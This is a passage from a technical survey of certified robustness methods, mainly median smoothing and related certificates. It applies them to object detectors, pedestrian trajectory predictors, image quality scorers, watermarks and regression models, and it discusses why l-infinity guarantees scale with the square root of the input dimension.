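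This avoids the computation needed to smooth every prediction, but it does not protect against an attacker who searches for one of the remaining 2%. Liu and colleagues also estimate that randomized smoothing would need 3.9 billion runs to certify a perturbation of 2/255. That estimate assumes a noise level so low that ε/σ = 6. With more noise, a few thousand runs are enough, though the detections are less accurate.

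None of these methods improves on the certified AP of 4.2% for COCO under worst-case l2 perturbations. Methods based on bound propagation do not yet scale to large detectors. One such method, *VerifIoU* (2024), certifies a detector that looks for a single runway. In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues described certified defences for object detection as being at an early stage. Their own detector limits how much most of its layers can amplify a perturbation, which makes it harder to attack, but it has no certificate.

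## Results on trajectories, image quality scores and other real-valued outputs

Much of the detector's loss came from matching boxes across noisy copies. A model that returns a fixed number of values in a fixed order needs no such matching, so median smoothing applies to it directly.

### Pedestrian trajectories

Self-driving cars have to predict where nearby pedestrians will walk. Bahari and colleagues smoothed models that take a pedestrian's last nine positions, 0.4 seconds apart, and predict the next 12. The input has 18 coordinates and the output has 24, with a separate median for each output coordinate. The perturbation budget is ε = 0.1 metres for all nine positions together, so an attacker can move one position by 10 centimetres or all nine by 3.3 centimetres each. The noise level σ ranges from 0.08 to 0.4 metres.

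The table gives the distance between the predicted and true final positions, then the largest such distance within the certified region. The collision rate is the share of cases in which the predicted path hits a neighbour's true path. In the last column, a case counts as a collision if a neighbour is anywhere inside the certified region.

| Base predictor | Final error, unsmoothed | Final error, smoothed | Worst case in region | Collisions, smoothed | Neighbour in region |
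|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 m | 1.26 m | 2.27 m | 8.0% | 46% |
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing increases the error of EqMotion, the most accurate model, by only two centimetres, but its certified regions are so large that more than half contain another person. D-Pool has a larger error but the smallest worst case, so the most accurate model is not the most stable one, although the difference is small.

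Medians gave considerably smaller regions than averages for all four models. Bahari and colleagues suggest that this is because outliers affect averages more. Their loose formula for averages probably also contributed to the difference, but they did not test the tighter bound of Kumar and colleagues.

A denoiser in front of the predictor shrinks the regions further. It reduced the distance from the centre of the final region to its corner from 1.20 to 0.78 metres at a final error of 1.2 metres, and from 0.80 to 0.57 metres at an error of 1.4 metres. In a 2024 draft, Bahari and colleagues used a Wiener filter, a classical method for removing noise from signals. The published version replaces it with a small diffusion model, which leaves slightly less noise (0.24 instead of 0.26 metres when the input noise is 0.40). But both versions report the same region sizes, so it is unclear how much the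 newer denoiser improves them.

The regions also grow if the attacker can perturb every pedestrian's past positions, with the distance to the corner rising from 0.99 to 1.21 metres. A version of EqMotion that predicts 20 alternative paths has a final error of 0.39 metres and a worst-case error of 1.38 metres. Both figures are for the path with the smallest worst-case error, which a car cannot identify without knowing the pedestrian's true future.

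Trajectory models are small enough for a graphics processor to process all 100 noisy copies of the input at once, so smoothing increased the time per prediction only from 0.07 to 0.10 seconds.

### Intervals without a confidence level

The published algorithm of Bahari and colleagues has no input for the failure probability η. The code in the 2024 draft uses the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the 100 outputs as the ends of the interval, without a safety margin.

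Each end of an interval is therefore too far inward about half the time. The 24 coordinates have 48 ends, so on average about 24 are too far inward. The worst case of 2.07 metres is an estimate, with no stated confidence, of what the median lemma would certify.

The order-statistic procedure would fix this. To keep the total failure probability to at most 1%, each end could fail with probability at most 0.0002. At σ = 0.2, the upper end would then have to be the 86th smallest of the 100 outputs instead of roughly the 69th. If the outputs follow a bell curve, this makes the interval about twice as wide. With 10,000 runs, the same correction would widen it by only about a tenth.

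Bahari and colleagues also attacked the original EqMotion on part of the data. Perturbations within the budget raised its final error from 1.12 to 1.73 metres. The estimated upper limit on the smoothed version's error was not much higher, at 1.87 metres. The comparison does not show how loose that limit is, because the attack was on the unsmoothed model.

### Certifying a verdict, or only testing it

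In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) replace the intervals with a yes-or-no test of whether the average distance between the predicted and true paths, over 12 positions, is within a chosen threshold. The majority-vote radius σΦ⁻¹(p) then applies, where p is the share of noisy copies that pass. This is equivalent to certifying that the median error stays below the threshold. They use 10,000 runs and a lower confidence limit on p, so their certificates have a stated failure probability of 0.001.

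The test requires the true future path, so it can evaluate a model on recorded data but cannot protect a car while it is driving. It also certifies the verdict, not the path the system returns. Zhang and colleagues obtain that path by clustering the noisy predictions and choosing a central one. Even if most noisy copies give a safe prediction under attack, the chosen path might not be safe.

The main experiments count only the best of 20 predictions. A stricter version requires all of a model's predictions to be close enough, which in practice means at least 99% of them. For one pedestrian outside a hotel, with σ = 0.3 metres and a tolerance of two metres, two of the four models reached a radius of 0.73 metres, the largest that 1,000 runs can certify. The other two could not be certified at that tolerance. One of them, MemoNet, reached 0.17 metres at a tolerance of three metres and 0.56 at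 five.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tests smoothing against attacks but does not compute certificates. The defense averages 20 noisy predictions of a vehicle's path instead of taking the median. The attacks change the vehicle's past steering and acceleration within physical limits, so the altered path remains drivable.

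On recordings from German roundabouts, an attack limited to 0.25 metres raised the average error of one model, Trajectron++, from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Adding noise to the positions and averaging reduced this to 1.41 metres. Using the same noise in the vehicle's controls during training and prediction reduced it to 0.49 metres, but raised the error without an attack to 0.38 metres. Without retraining, too much control noise raised the error under attack to 10.6 metres. Schumann and colleagues found a setting for both models tested that reduced the error under every attack they tried, but a stronger attack might still succeed.

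### Image quality scores

Video services and public benchmarks use neural networks to score image quality. A developer can cheat such a benchmark by adding a perturbation that raises the score without improving the image. The model returns a single number, and a small certified interval limits how much a perturbation can raise it.

Plain median smoothing works poorly for scoring image quality because the added noise lowers the quality of the picture. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a small denoising network, in a method called DMS-IQA. It trains the network to restore the original pixels, keep the model's score close to its score for the clean picture, and make the scores rank pictures in the same order as human viewers do.

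They tested five scoring models with 2,000 noisy runs per picture, using a weak setting (σ = 0.12, ε = 0.06) and a strong one (σ = 0.18, ε = 0.36). The table shows averages over the five models for KonIQ, a collection of about 10,000 photographs with human ratings. The loss is how much smoothing reduces the rank correlation between a model's scores and those ratings, where 1 means identical order. The width is the length of the full certified interval as a share of the model's score range.

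| Method | Loss, weak setting | Width, weak setting | Loss, strong setting | Width, strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 0.25 | 1.3% | 0.38 | 5.3% |
| With an ordinary denoiser | 0.10 | 1.5% | 0.14 | 6.8% |
| DMS-IQA | 0.06 | 1.0% | 0.09 | 4.3% |

An ordinary denoiser preserves more of the correlation than no denoiser, but it gives wider intervals. Noise makes good and bad pictures look more alike, so their scores move closer together and react less to a perturbation. The denoiser restores the differences between pictures and some of that sensitivity. DMS-IQA has the narrowest intervals on KonIQ, but its intervals on the other two collections are wider than those of plain median smoothing.

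Shumitskaya and colleagues also generated attacks with a budget of 0.36. These raised the undefended scores by 5.0% of the range on average and the DMS-IQA scores by 0.14%, while the certificate allowed an increase of 2.1%. They designed the attacks to fool the undefended models, and an attack aimed at the smoothed score could raise it more, so the gap between 0.14% and 2.1% does not mean that the certificate is loose.

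Their rule for the largest usable budget is too generous. With 2,000 runs, it allows ε/σ up to 3.295, which only ensures that the required percentile comes before the last output. At that ratio, even the largest output would fall below the true percentile 37% of the time. Their experiments use ratios of 2 or less, where 2,000 runs are enough for a proper confidence limit.

Certification made scoring about 300 times slower, on a machine with seven graphics processors.

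### Adding the noise to features

A scoring model turns a picture into a list of features, then computes a score from them. *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) adds the noise to the features instead of the picture. The large network that extracts features runs once, and a small added network reduces its output to 512 numbers between 0 and 1. The method then makes 2,000 noisy copies of these numbers, runs only the small scoring network on each copy, and returns the median score.

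The median lemma holds for the scoring network, but it limits changes to the features, while an attacker changes the picture. To connect the two, the method computes the Jacobian J of the feature extractor. This matrix describes how each feature responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Its largest singular value, ‖J‖, is the greatest factor by which the extractor can stretch a tiny perturbation. If σ_f is the noise level in the features, the method reports an input radius of

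ε = σ_f / ‖J‖.

A perturbation of this length should move the features by at most σ_f. The ratio in the median lemma is then 1, and the interval runs from the 15.9th to the 84.1st percentile of the noisy scores, plus a margin for sampling error.

The argument assumes that the extractor is linear near the picture, but a neural network can become steeper a short distance away. For example, a single feature x² has slope 0.2 at x = 0.1, so with σ_f = 0.1 the formula gives a radius of 0.5. But moving x to 0.6 changes the feature by 0.35, more than three times the allowed amount. A proof would need an upper limit on ‖J‖ over all allowed perturbations. Without one, the interval is certified for changes to the features but only approximate for changes to the picture. The method gives no certificate when ‖J‖ is very small, which happened for 1.5% of pictures, because the formula would then return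 an enormous radius.

The scores themselves are much better. The table compares methods on KonIQ, averaged over three scoring models:

| Method | Rank correlation, σ = 0.1 | Rank correlation, σ = 0.5 | Time with certificate | Time without certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 0.66 | −0.04 | 4.2 s | 3.8 s |
| DMS-IQA | 0.86 | 0.70 | 7.9 s | 7.4 s |
| FS-IQA | 0.91 | 0.91 | 6.9 s | 0.033 s |

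Without a certificate, FS-IQA is over 200 times as fast as DMS-IQA because it runs the large network only once. Computing the Jacobian for the certificate removes most of this advantage. The correlations are harder to compare because σ describes noise in the features in FS-IQA but noise in the pixels in the other methods, so equal values of σ do not give equal protection. Shumitskaya and colleagues plot FS-IQA's interval widths against the input radius and find that the widths grow with the noise level, but their correlation tables do not compare the methods at equal radii.

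In the same experiments, averaging the noisy scores instead of taking their median did not significantly change the correlation with human ratings. For these models, choosing the mean or the median affects the certificate much more than the accuracy.

### Rewards, watermarks and noise levels

An attacker may perturb what a game-playing software agent observes before each of its decisions. *CROP* certifies the median of the agent's total reward by treating all the perturbations in a game as a single vector. If each perturbation has length at most ε, the combined length over H steps is at most ε√H, which replaces ε in the median lemma. In a game of 100 steps, even a limit of σ/10 per step allows a combined length of σ.

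The tests used two Atari games. In Freeway, some agents still played well with σ = 1.0. In Pong, suitable noise levels were around 0.01 to 0.03, and the certificates were much weaker. The proof assumes a fixed list of perturbations, so it doesn't cover an attacker who watches the game and chooses each perturbation after seeing the effects of earlier noise. The bound on the average reward in *Policy Smoothing* does cover such attackers.

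In image watermarking, the choice of which number to smooth makes a large difference. A company hides a string of bits in the pictures its model generates, and a detector later checks whether enough of the decoded bits match. In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared smoothing each bit separately with taking the median of the share of matching bits. If the lower bound on this median is above the detection threshold, no allowed perturbation can remove the watermark. If the upper bound for a picture without a watermark is below the threshold, no allowed perturbation can forge one.

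Smoothing the share worked better, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to relations between the bits. Smoothing the share can also help when bits fail independently. Suppose a watermark has 30 bits, and each is wrong on 10% of noisy copies. At ε/σ = 1.5, an attacker could flip any single bit's majority, so certifying each bit separately guarantees nothing. But about 93% of noisy copies have at least 25 correct bits, and the median lemma guarantees that the median number of correct bits stays at 24 or more.

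Median smoothing can also protect one part of another defence, such as the network of Hase and colleagues that chooses a noise level for each picture. The certified interval limits which noise levels an attack can make the network choose, and the classifier's label has to be stable at all of them.

The certified accuracy is approximate because only three noise levels were checked, the two ends of the interval and the median. It was close to that of ordinary smoothing for small perturbations but lower for larger ones, where the interval of possible noise levels was wide. Limiting the noise level to a fixed range, such as 0.16 to 0.24, reduced this gap.

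### Why some intervals are narrow and others wide

The linear predictor explains much of the difference between tasks. Its certified interval extends ε‖a‖ to either side of its prediction, where ‖a‖ is the l2 norm of its weight vector. The average brightness of a 512-by-384-pixel colour picture gives each of 589,824 numbers the same weight, so ‖a‖ is 1/768. With ε = 0.36, a perturbation can change this average by less than 0.05% of its range. Quality scores also combine information from the whole picture, though less evenly, and DMS-IQA certifies them to within about 2% on either side for the same ε.

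Trajectory models have to extrapolate, which amplifies small errors. The simplest prediction assumes that a pedestrian keeps the speed and direction of the last step. The final position is then 13 times the last observed position minus 12 times the one before it, so ‖a‖ is 17.7. A budget of 0.1 metres gives an interval of ±1.77 metres in each coordinate. Fitting a constant-speed straight line to all nine positions reduces this to ±0.21 metres. The distance from the centre of the final region to its corner is 2.50 metres for the first method, 0.30 metres for the second and 0.99 metres for EqMotion. Extrapolation also explains why Bahari and colleagues found wider intervals for later positions.

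Jumps in the output also make intervals wide, as they did for objects the detector found in only some noisy copies. In a game, the score can jump because a single changed action can lose a point.

A useless model can also give narrow intervals, since a constant prediction has an interval of width zero. Plain median smoothing of quality scores comes close to this at σ = 0.5, where the scores no longer correlate with human ratings. Users therefore have to compare the width with the differences that matter to them. If two pictures' certified intervals do not overlap, no allowed attack on either or both can reverse their order. With intervals about 4% as wide as the score range, many pairs do not overlap. For a pedestrian's predicted position, an interval of one metre to either side can include both the pavement and the road.

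## Other ways to certify real-valued outputs under l2 perturbations

Median smoothing starts from a perturbation budget and computes how far the output can move. In several newer methods, the user instead chooses how far the output may move, and the method computes the largest perturbation that cannot move it further. One can also use the median lemma this way, by finding the largest ε whose certified interval fits inside the accepted range.

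The box edge, whose noisy positions are normally distributed with mean 208 and standard deviation 5 pixels, allows a direct comparison. If the user accepts any position within 8.2 pixels of 208, about 5% of the noisy outputs fall above the accepted range and 5% below it. The median's certified interval extends 5ε/σ pixels to either side of 208, so it fits inside the range up to ε = 1.64σ.

### Counting outputs in an accepted range

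Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, certify the share of noisy outputs that land in the accepted range. They run the base predictor on noisy copies of the input and compute a cautious lower limit p on this share. If the user requires a share of at least q under attack, the certified radius is

ε = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

This applies the Lipschitz lemma to whether an output is in the range. For the box edge, p = 0.9, so requiring q = 0.8 gives a radius of 0.44σ. Requiring q = 0.5 gives 1.28σ, the same radius as for a majority vote between "in the range" and "outside it".

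When a model has several outputs, each has its own range and radius, and the smallest radius is the one that holds for all of them. A user can enlarge this radius by widening the range of the most sensitive output or excluding that output. The required share q of noisy copies in range also applies to each output separately, so with three outputs and q = 0.8, all three might be in range together on only 40% of the copies.

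The guarantee covers a single noisy run, so at q = 0.8 an attacker may still push one run in five out of the range. *RS-Reg* shows that averaging many runs can make the certificate worse. The bound for averages assumes that the outputs have known limits and that any output outside the accepted range could equal one of those limits. If 4% of the box edge positions moved to 416 and the rest stayed at 208, the average would leave the accepted range. Since 10% of the outputs already miss the range before any attack, the bound certifies nothing. To get a useful result for averages, the method lets the user accept a wider range for the smoothed output than for the base predictor.

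### Trimming both tails

One extreme output can move an average by any amount. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) therefore sort the n noisy outputs, drop a fraction α from each end and average the rest. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary average. As α approaches one half, only the middle of the sorted list remains, so the result approaches the median.

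Suppose that under attack each noisy output lands in the accepted range with probability at least q. Let k be αn rounded to a whole number, the number of outputs dropped from each end. The trimmed average then lands in the range with probability at least

P(Binomial(n, 1 − q) ≤ k) = I_q(n − k, k + 1),

where I_q is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard way to write binomial sums. The proof considers the number of outputs that miss the range. If there are at most k misses, trimming removes all of them, even if they all lie at the same end. The remaining outputs are in the range, and so is their average. If there are more than k misses, the proof assumes that the average is outside.

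With 50 runs and q = 0.9, the guarantee depends strongly on α:

| Trimming fraction α | Outputs dropped from each end | Guaranteed probability of a valid result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 62% |
| 0.15 | 8 | 94% |
| 0.20 | 10 | 99% |

A little trimming is therefore worse than using a single noisy run, which is valid 90% of the time. The break-even point is α = 0.15, which drops eight outputs. Rekavandi and colleagues put it at 0.136, but that rounds to seven dropped outputs and a guarantee of only 88%.

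The method finds the q at which this probability equals the user's desired success rate, then puts that q into the formula from *RS-Reg* to get a radius. The resulting guarantee directly covers the value computed from n runs, whereas the median lemma covers the true median over all noise draws.

The main experiment tested DSAC\*, which estimates a camera's position from a photograph. It used 1,633 photographs of three outdoor scenes in Cambridge, with accepted errors of one or five metres per coordinate and required success rates of 80% or 90%. Rekavandi and colleagues scored each method by its error under attack, plus 1.5 metres whenever the perturbation was longer than the certified radius. Trimming with α = 0.35 gave a lower median score than a single noisy run at every perturbation size. In the largest scene, it roughly matched the earlier averaging method, which needed a much wider accepted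 range. Photographs with poor lighting, awkward angles or obstructed views often received no certificate.

These guarantees are much weaker than the median intervals for object detection. The share p was estimated from 100 runs at 75% confidence, so it could be too high for up to a quarter of the photographs, and the 80% success rate allows further failures. The radii were also small. Even if all 100 runs landed in the range, the certified radius in the largest scene (σ = 0.05) could not exceed about 0.09.

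The predictor in this experiment was already close to median smoothing. It used ten runs, so trimming 35% from each end left two or four outputs, depending on whether 3.5 is rounded up or down. If two remain, their average is the usual sample median of ten numbers. A separate test on an artificial function used five runs, and trimming left only the middle output. The results were almost always valid, but the test tried random perturbations instead of searching for harmful ones.

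### Why counting all misses gives a smaller radius

With many runs, the trimmed average stays in the range as long as the share of misses is below α. The radius therefore approaches σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)), which for the box edge is 0.90σ at α = 0.35 and 1.26σ at α = 0.49. As α approaches one half, the radius rises toward a limit of 1.28σ. The predictor is then nearly the median, for which the percentile bound gives 1.64σ.

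The difference comes from how each proof counts misses. The proof for trimmed averages adds the 5% above the range to the 5% below it and asks when an attack could raise the total from 10% to 50%. That takes a perturbation of

σΦ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28σ.

But the median leaves the range only if half of the outputs lie beyond the same end. Starting from 5%, that takes a perturbation of

σΦ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.64σ.

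At a length of 1.5σ, for example, up to 59% of the outputs could fall outside the range, but at most 44% could be above it and at most 44% below it, so the median would still be inside.

The table shows both radii when the misses are split evenly between the two ends:

| Share beyond each end | Share in range | Radius, all misses counted together | Radius, each end bounded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
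| 0.5% | 99% | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |
| 5% | 90% | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| 15% | 70% | 0.52σ | 1.04σ |
| 25% | 50% | 0 | 0.67σ |
| 30% | 40% | none | 0.52σ |

Bounding each end separately can thus certify a prediction even when most of the noisy outputs fall outside the accepted range. The advantage disappears if these outputs all fall on the same side of the range, since both methods then count the same outputs. Separate bounds need two confidence limits instead of one, but this makes little difference with a few thousand runs.

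Bounding the misses at each end separately would also improve alpha-smoothing, because dropping k outputs from each end removes every miss as long as neither end has more than k. For the box edge at α = 0.35, this would raise the large-sample radius from 0.90σ to 1.26σ.

### Using the variance and the gradient

Zhang and Frank's certificate for the average doesn't count outputs at all. The simplest version uses only the standard deviation s of the noisy outputs. If the average may move by at most t, their bound on its movement gives a radius of

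R = σ √(ln(1 + t²/s²)).

For the box edge, with t = 8.2 and s = 5, this is 1.14σ, less than either method of counting.

The gradient can tighten this bound. Let G be the length of the gradient of the average at the clean input. Zhang and Frank prove that s is at least σG, with equality only for a linear predictor. The gradient therefore accounts for part of the spread and leaves the rest for a worst-case curve that has no slope at the clean input. A perturbation of length ε can move the average by at most

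εG + √(s² − σ²G²) × √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²).

The first term is the effect of the slope, which is largest when the perturbation points along the gradient, and the second is the effect of curvature. For a linear predictor, the second term is zero and the bound is exact, as the median smoothing bound is. If the gradient is zero, only the second term remains, and for small perturbations it grows with the square of ε.

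The bound uses only the gradient's length, so the method doesn't have to estimate every entry of the gradient, which would take far too many noisy runs for an image. When the output has known limits, a numerical version of the method also uses them.

For outputs that follow a bell curve, one can work out how the certificates compare. The table uses the box edge, exact statistics and no output limits:

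| Accepted movement | Median, each end separately | All misses counted together | Average, variance only | Average, variance and zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1.25 pixels | 0.25σ | none | 0.25σ | 0.58σ |
| ±5 pixels | 1.00σ | 0.48σ | 0.83σ | 1.07σ |
| ±8.2 pixels | 1.64σ | 1.28σ | 1.14σ | 1.30σ |
| ±15 pixels | 3.00σ | 2.78σ | 1.52σ | 1.59σ |

Knowing that the gradient is zero more than doubles the certified radius when only a small change in the output is accepted. When larger changes are accepted, the median gives the better certificate, because the percentiles rule out exponentially growing predictors that the variance allows.

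### Digit rotation and age estimation

Zhang and Frank compared their certificate with alpha-smoothing on two tasks, using 100 images for each. The first network estimates how far someone has rotated a handwritten digit, with an accepted movement of 10 degrees. The second estimates a person's age from a photograph, with an accepted movement of six years. For each method they chose the σ with the largest average radius:

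| Method | Mean radius, digit rotation | Mean radius, age |
|---|---|---|
| Variance and gradient | 0.210 (σ = 0.75) | 2.152 (σ = 0.75) |
| Variance only | 0.090 (σ = 0.06) | 1.651 (σ = 0.75) |
| Alpha-smoothing | 0.120 (σ = 0.06) | 0.817 (σ = 0.75) |

Both variance-based methods also use the mean and the output limits. The gradient version certified a larger radius than alpha-smoothing for 94 of the digits and 76 of the faces. Alpha-smoothing gave no certificate for six digits and 59 faces. The gradient version also certified larger radii on three artificial functions of two variables. A numerical search could find the true radius for these functions, and neither method certified a radius larger than the true one.

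Part of the gap arises because the methods certify different things. Alpha-smoothing needs an accepted range that does not depend on the runs it counts, so its range is centred on the base predictor's output for the clean image. If noise shifts the outputs away from that value, the certificate fails even when the noisy outputs are stable. The variance-based certificates are centred on the smoothed prediction. Zhang and Frank point out that centring alpha-smoothing's range on the smoothed prediction would invalidate its proof, since the centre would become random. Computing the centre from a separate batch of runs would solve this.

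The largest radii also come from very strong noise. At σ = 0.75, on pixel values between 0 and 1, little of the picture remains. For age, the variance-only radius of 1.651 implies that the predictions for a typical face varied by less than a year from one noise draw to the next. Yet for 59 faces, alpha-smoothing found too few predictions within six years of the one for the clean photograph. The most likely explanation is that the model returns a similar age for almost any very noisy picture, which would make its predictions easy to certify but of little use. Zhang and Frank report that the error in age grows with the noise level.

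On digits the noise had the opposite effect. The variance-only radius at σ = 0.75 was 0.064, which implies a standard deviation of more than 100 degrees, about the same as for angles picked at random. An average of such scattered angles would barely depend on the digit, giving it a small gradient and a large certified radius. Such an average is hard to reconcile with the reported result that 95% of digits had a prediction within 10 degrees of the truth and a radius of at least 0.15. The appendix describes the scored prediction as both the "clean model prediction" and the smoothed model's output. If it was the clean model's prediction, the reported accuracy is that of the network without smoothing.

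### When the estimates are wrong

Zhang and Frank use a large-sample approximation for the variance and the gradient, which treats the estimation errors as normally distributed. For the gradient, the theorem behind this approximation also requires a nonzero gradient, although the method gains most when the gradient is close to zero. They use a point estimate of the mean, with no confidence interval.

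To test the certificates, they attacked the smoothed digit predictor at σ = 0.5, where the stated confidence was 95%. For two of the 100 digits, a perturbation shorter than the certified radius moved the average by more than 10 degrees, so those radii were too large, by factors of 2.6 and 1.5. For 18 digits, the attack found no perturbation of length up to 5.0 that moved the average this far. For the other 82, it needed perturbations 3.4 times the certified radius on average.

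Two failures are within the stated rate of 5%, but a stronger attack might expose more. The binomial formula for median smoothing doesn't use a normal approximation, which matters most at confidence levels such as 99.999%, where that approximation is least reliable.

### The missing comparison with median intervals

None of the three papers compares its certificate with the percentile interval of Chiang and colleagues. Zhang and Frank's experiments come closest, since alpha-smoothing with α = 0.49 and 500 outputs averages only the middle ten, which makes it nearly the median. But they compute its radius by counting all misses together, which gives a looser certificate than the median's.

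The papers' descriptions of median smoothing may explain the omission. Rekavandi and colleagues present alpha-smoothing as the first smoothing certificate for continuous, unbounded outputs. They write that the analysis by Chiang and colleagues rescales a classifier's outputs to a wider range, which limits the choice of model. That describes the bound on the average, which Chiang and colleagues include to show why they use medians instead. In their 2020 paper, they state that the median lemma does not require bounded outputs. They give the example of noisy outputs that follow a standard normal distribution, whose median can move by at most ‖δ‖/σ.

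Zhang and Frank write that Chiang and colleagues "discretize the output space" for object detection. The detector uses bins only to decide which box goes in which slot. The positions of the box edges remain continuous, and the lemma involves no bins.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, use the median much as Chiang and colleagues do, but to defend against attackers who alter the training data instead of the input. They observe that a median turns certified regression into certified voting.

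It is unknown whether the median would have done better on digits or ages. For age, the 5,000 runs per face would have been enough to certify a median up to a radius of about 2.4 at σ = 0.75, with a 5% failure probability for each bound. Certifying a face at that radius would require all 5,000 of its outputs to lie within six years of their median. One could check this by sorting the existing outputs, without running the model again.

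## Converting an l2 guarantee into an l-infinity guarantee

All the certificates so far limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Many robustness tests on images instead limit its l-infinity norm to r, often 2/255 or 8/255 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The same median smoothing procedure can cover these attacks, but the l2 radius it must certify for a given r grows with the number of input dimensions d.

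### The factor √d

If no entry of δ is larger than r, the d squared entries add up to at most dr², so ‖δ‖ ≤ r√d. An l2 budget of ε therefore covers l-infinity perturbations up to

r = ε/√d.

In the median lemma, r√d takes the place of ε, and the certified interval runs from the Φ(−r√d/σ) percentile to the Φ(r√d/σ) percentile.

| Input | d | √d | l2 budget | l-infinity budget covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
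| Nine pedestrian positions | 18 | 4.2 | 0.1 m | 0.024 m |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 55 | 1.74 | 8/255 |
| Detector's photograph, 416 by 416 | 519,168 | 721 | 0.36 | 0.13/255 |

For the detector, certifying against a change of up to 1/255 in each pixel value would take an l2 budget of 2.83. Since 2,000 runs can certify an l2 radius of at most 2.53σ, σ would have to be at least 1.1, which is more than the difference between black and white. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a label that wins 90% of the vote needs σ = 1.36. The pedestrian model loses much less in the conversion, since an l-infinity budget of 0.1 metres per coordinate has an l2 length of 0.42 metres, about the same as the largest noise level that Bahari and colleagues used.

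With Gaussian noise, no method that uses only the output distribution can improve on this conversion. The worst-case predictor for the median lemma can be oriented in any direction, including the diagonal along which all inputs increase equally. Raising every input by r is a step of length r√d along that diagonal, which moves the median to the end of the interval.

A particular predictor may be more stable than the conversion guarantees. For a linear predictor with weights a, the largest possible change is r times the sum of the absolute weights, while the conversion gives r√d‖a‖. For the earlier three-pixel predictor with weights (2, −1, 2) and r = 0.10, the largest change is 0.50 and the conversion gives 0.52. The gap is wider for the predictor that assumes the pedestrian keeps the speed of the last step, where the values are 25r and 75r, because each predicted coordinate uses only two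 of the 18 inputs. But the distribution of noisy outputs doesn't show how many inputs the predictor uses.

### Three barriers for other kinds of noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected in 2019 that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. Three papers from 2020 showed that changing the noise does not remove the factor √d for l-infinity.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across the inputs, with a continuous, symmetric distribution and standard deviation σ. The certificate may use only the probabilities of the top two labels. With two labels, and a probability p for the winner, they prove that the certified l-infinity radius is at most

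σ / √(2d(1 − p)).

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of the inputs. The noise in this sum has standard deviation σ√d, but raising every input by r shifts the sum by rd, which is r√d/σ standard deviations. For large d, the summed noise is approximately Gaussian whatever its distribution in each pixel, so other noise behaves much like Gaussian noise. At p = 0.9, the upper limit on the radius is 2.24σ/√d and Gaussian noise achieves 1.28σ/√d, so a different distribution could improve the radius by at most 75%, however many pixels there are.

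Uniform noise does worse than Gaussian noise, with a certified l-infinity radius below 2√3σ/d, even though it fills a cube and the l-infinity attacks also form a cube. When d is large, two cubes shifted against each other along every axis overlap little, so a classifier can easily tell them apart. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, uniform noise can certify at most 0.07/255 even if all noisy copies agree, while Gaussian noise certifies 1.5/255 when 90% agree.

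Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution, including one that is correlated between pixels, as long as it is the same for every input. The guarantee must hold for every base classifier whenever the top label's probability leads the runner-up's by more than some gap γ. Their theorem says that the average noise variance per pixel must then be at least

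r²d(1 − γ)/(800γ²).

The proof has three steps:

1. The noise cloud and a copy shifted by an allowed perturbation must be hard to tell apart. Otherwise, a classifier that distinguished them would change its answer and break the guarantee.
2. Along the direction of a shift of length L, no interval of length L can contain more than a fraction γ of the noise. The noise must therefore spread over a distance of at least about L/γ.
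3. The cube of l-infinity perturbations has many corners at right angles to each other. With four pixels, the sign patterns (+,+,+,+), (+,−,+,−), (+,+,−,−) and (+,−,−,+) give four such corners, each at distance 2r from the centre. In d dimensions there are at least d/2 of them, at distances of order r√d. The noise has to be wide in all these directions, and by Pythagoras's theorem its squared length is then of order r²d².

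Averaged over the d pixels, this is a variance of order r²d per pixel. A further argument, which repeatedly removes the noisiest pixel, shows that 99% of the pixels need a variance of this order.

The theorem establishes how the noise must grow, but its constants are loose. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, r = 8/255 and γ = 0.5, it requires a noise level of at least 0.6. Gaussian noise needs σ = 18 for the same guarantee, and the theorem doesn't rule out another distribution that achieves it with a noise level between 0.6 and 18.

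Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, also let the noise distribution vary arbitrarily from input to input, an approach Kumar and colleagues had suggested exploring. They assume that the certificate uses only the probability of a label. They also assume that smoothing keeps enough information about the input that, for any two inputs at least distance 1 apart, some base classifier gives noticeably different probabilities after smoothing. Under these conditions, the certified l-infinity radius is again at most of order 1/√d.

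The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions. This map has to keep nearby inputs close together without merging distant ones. In l-infinity distance, adding d separate one-pixel changes of size 1, with any signs, gives a total change that still has size 1. Among probability distributions, however, randomly combining d changes gives a typical difference of order √d times a single one. Cotype, a measure from geometry, expresses this mismatch, which forces any such map to stretch some distances by a factor of order √d relative to others.

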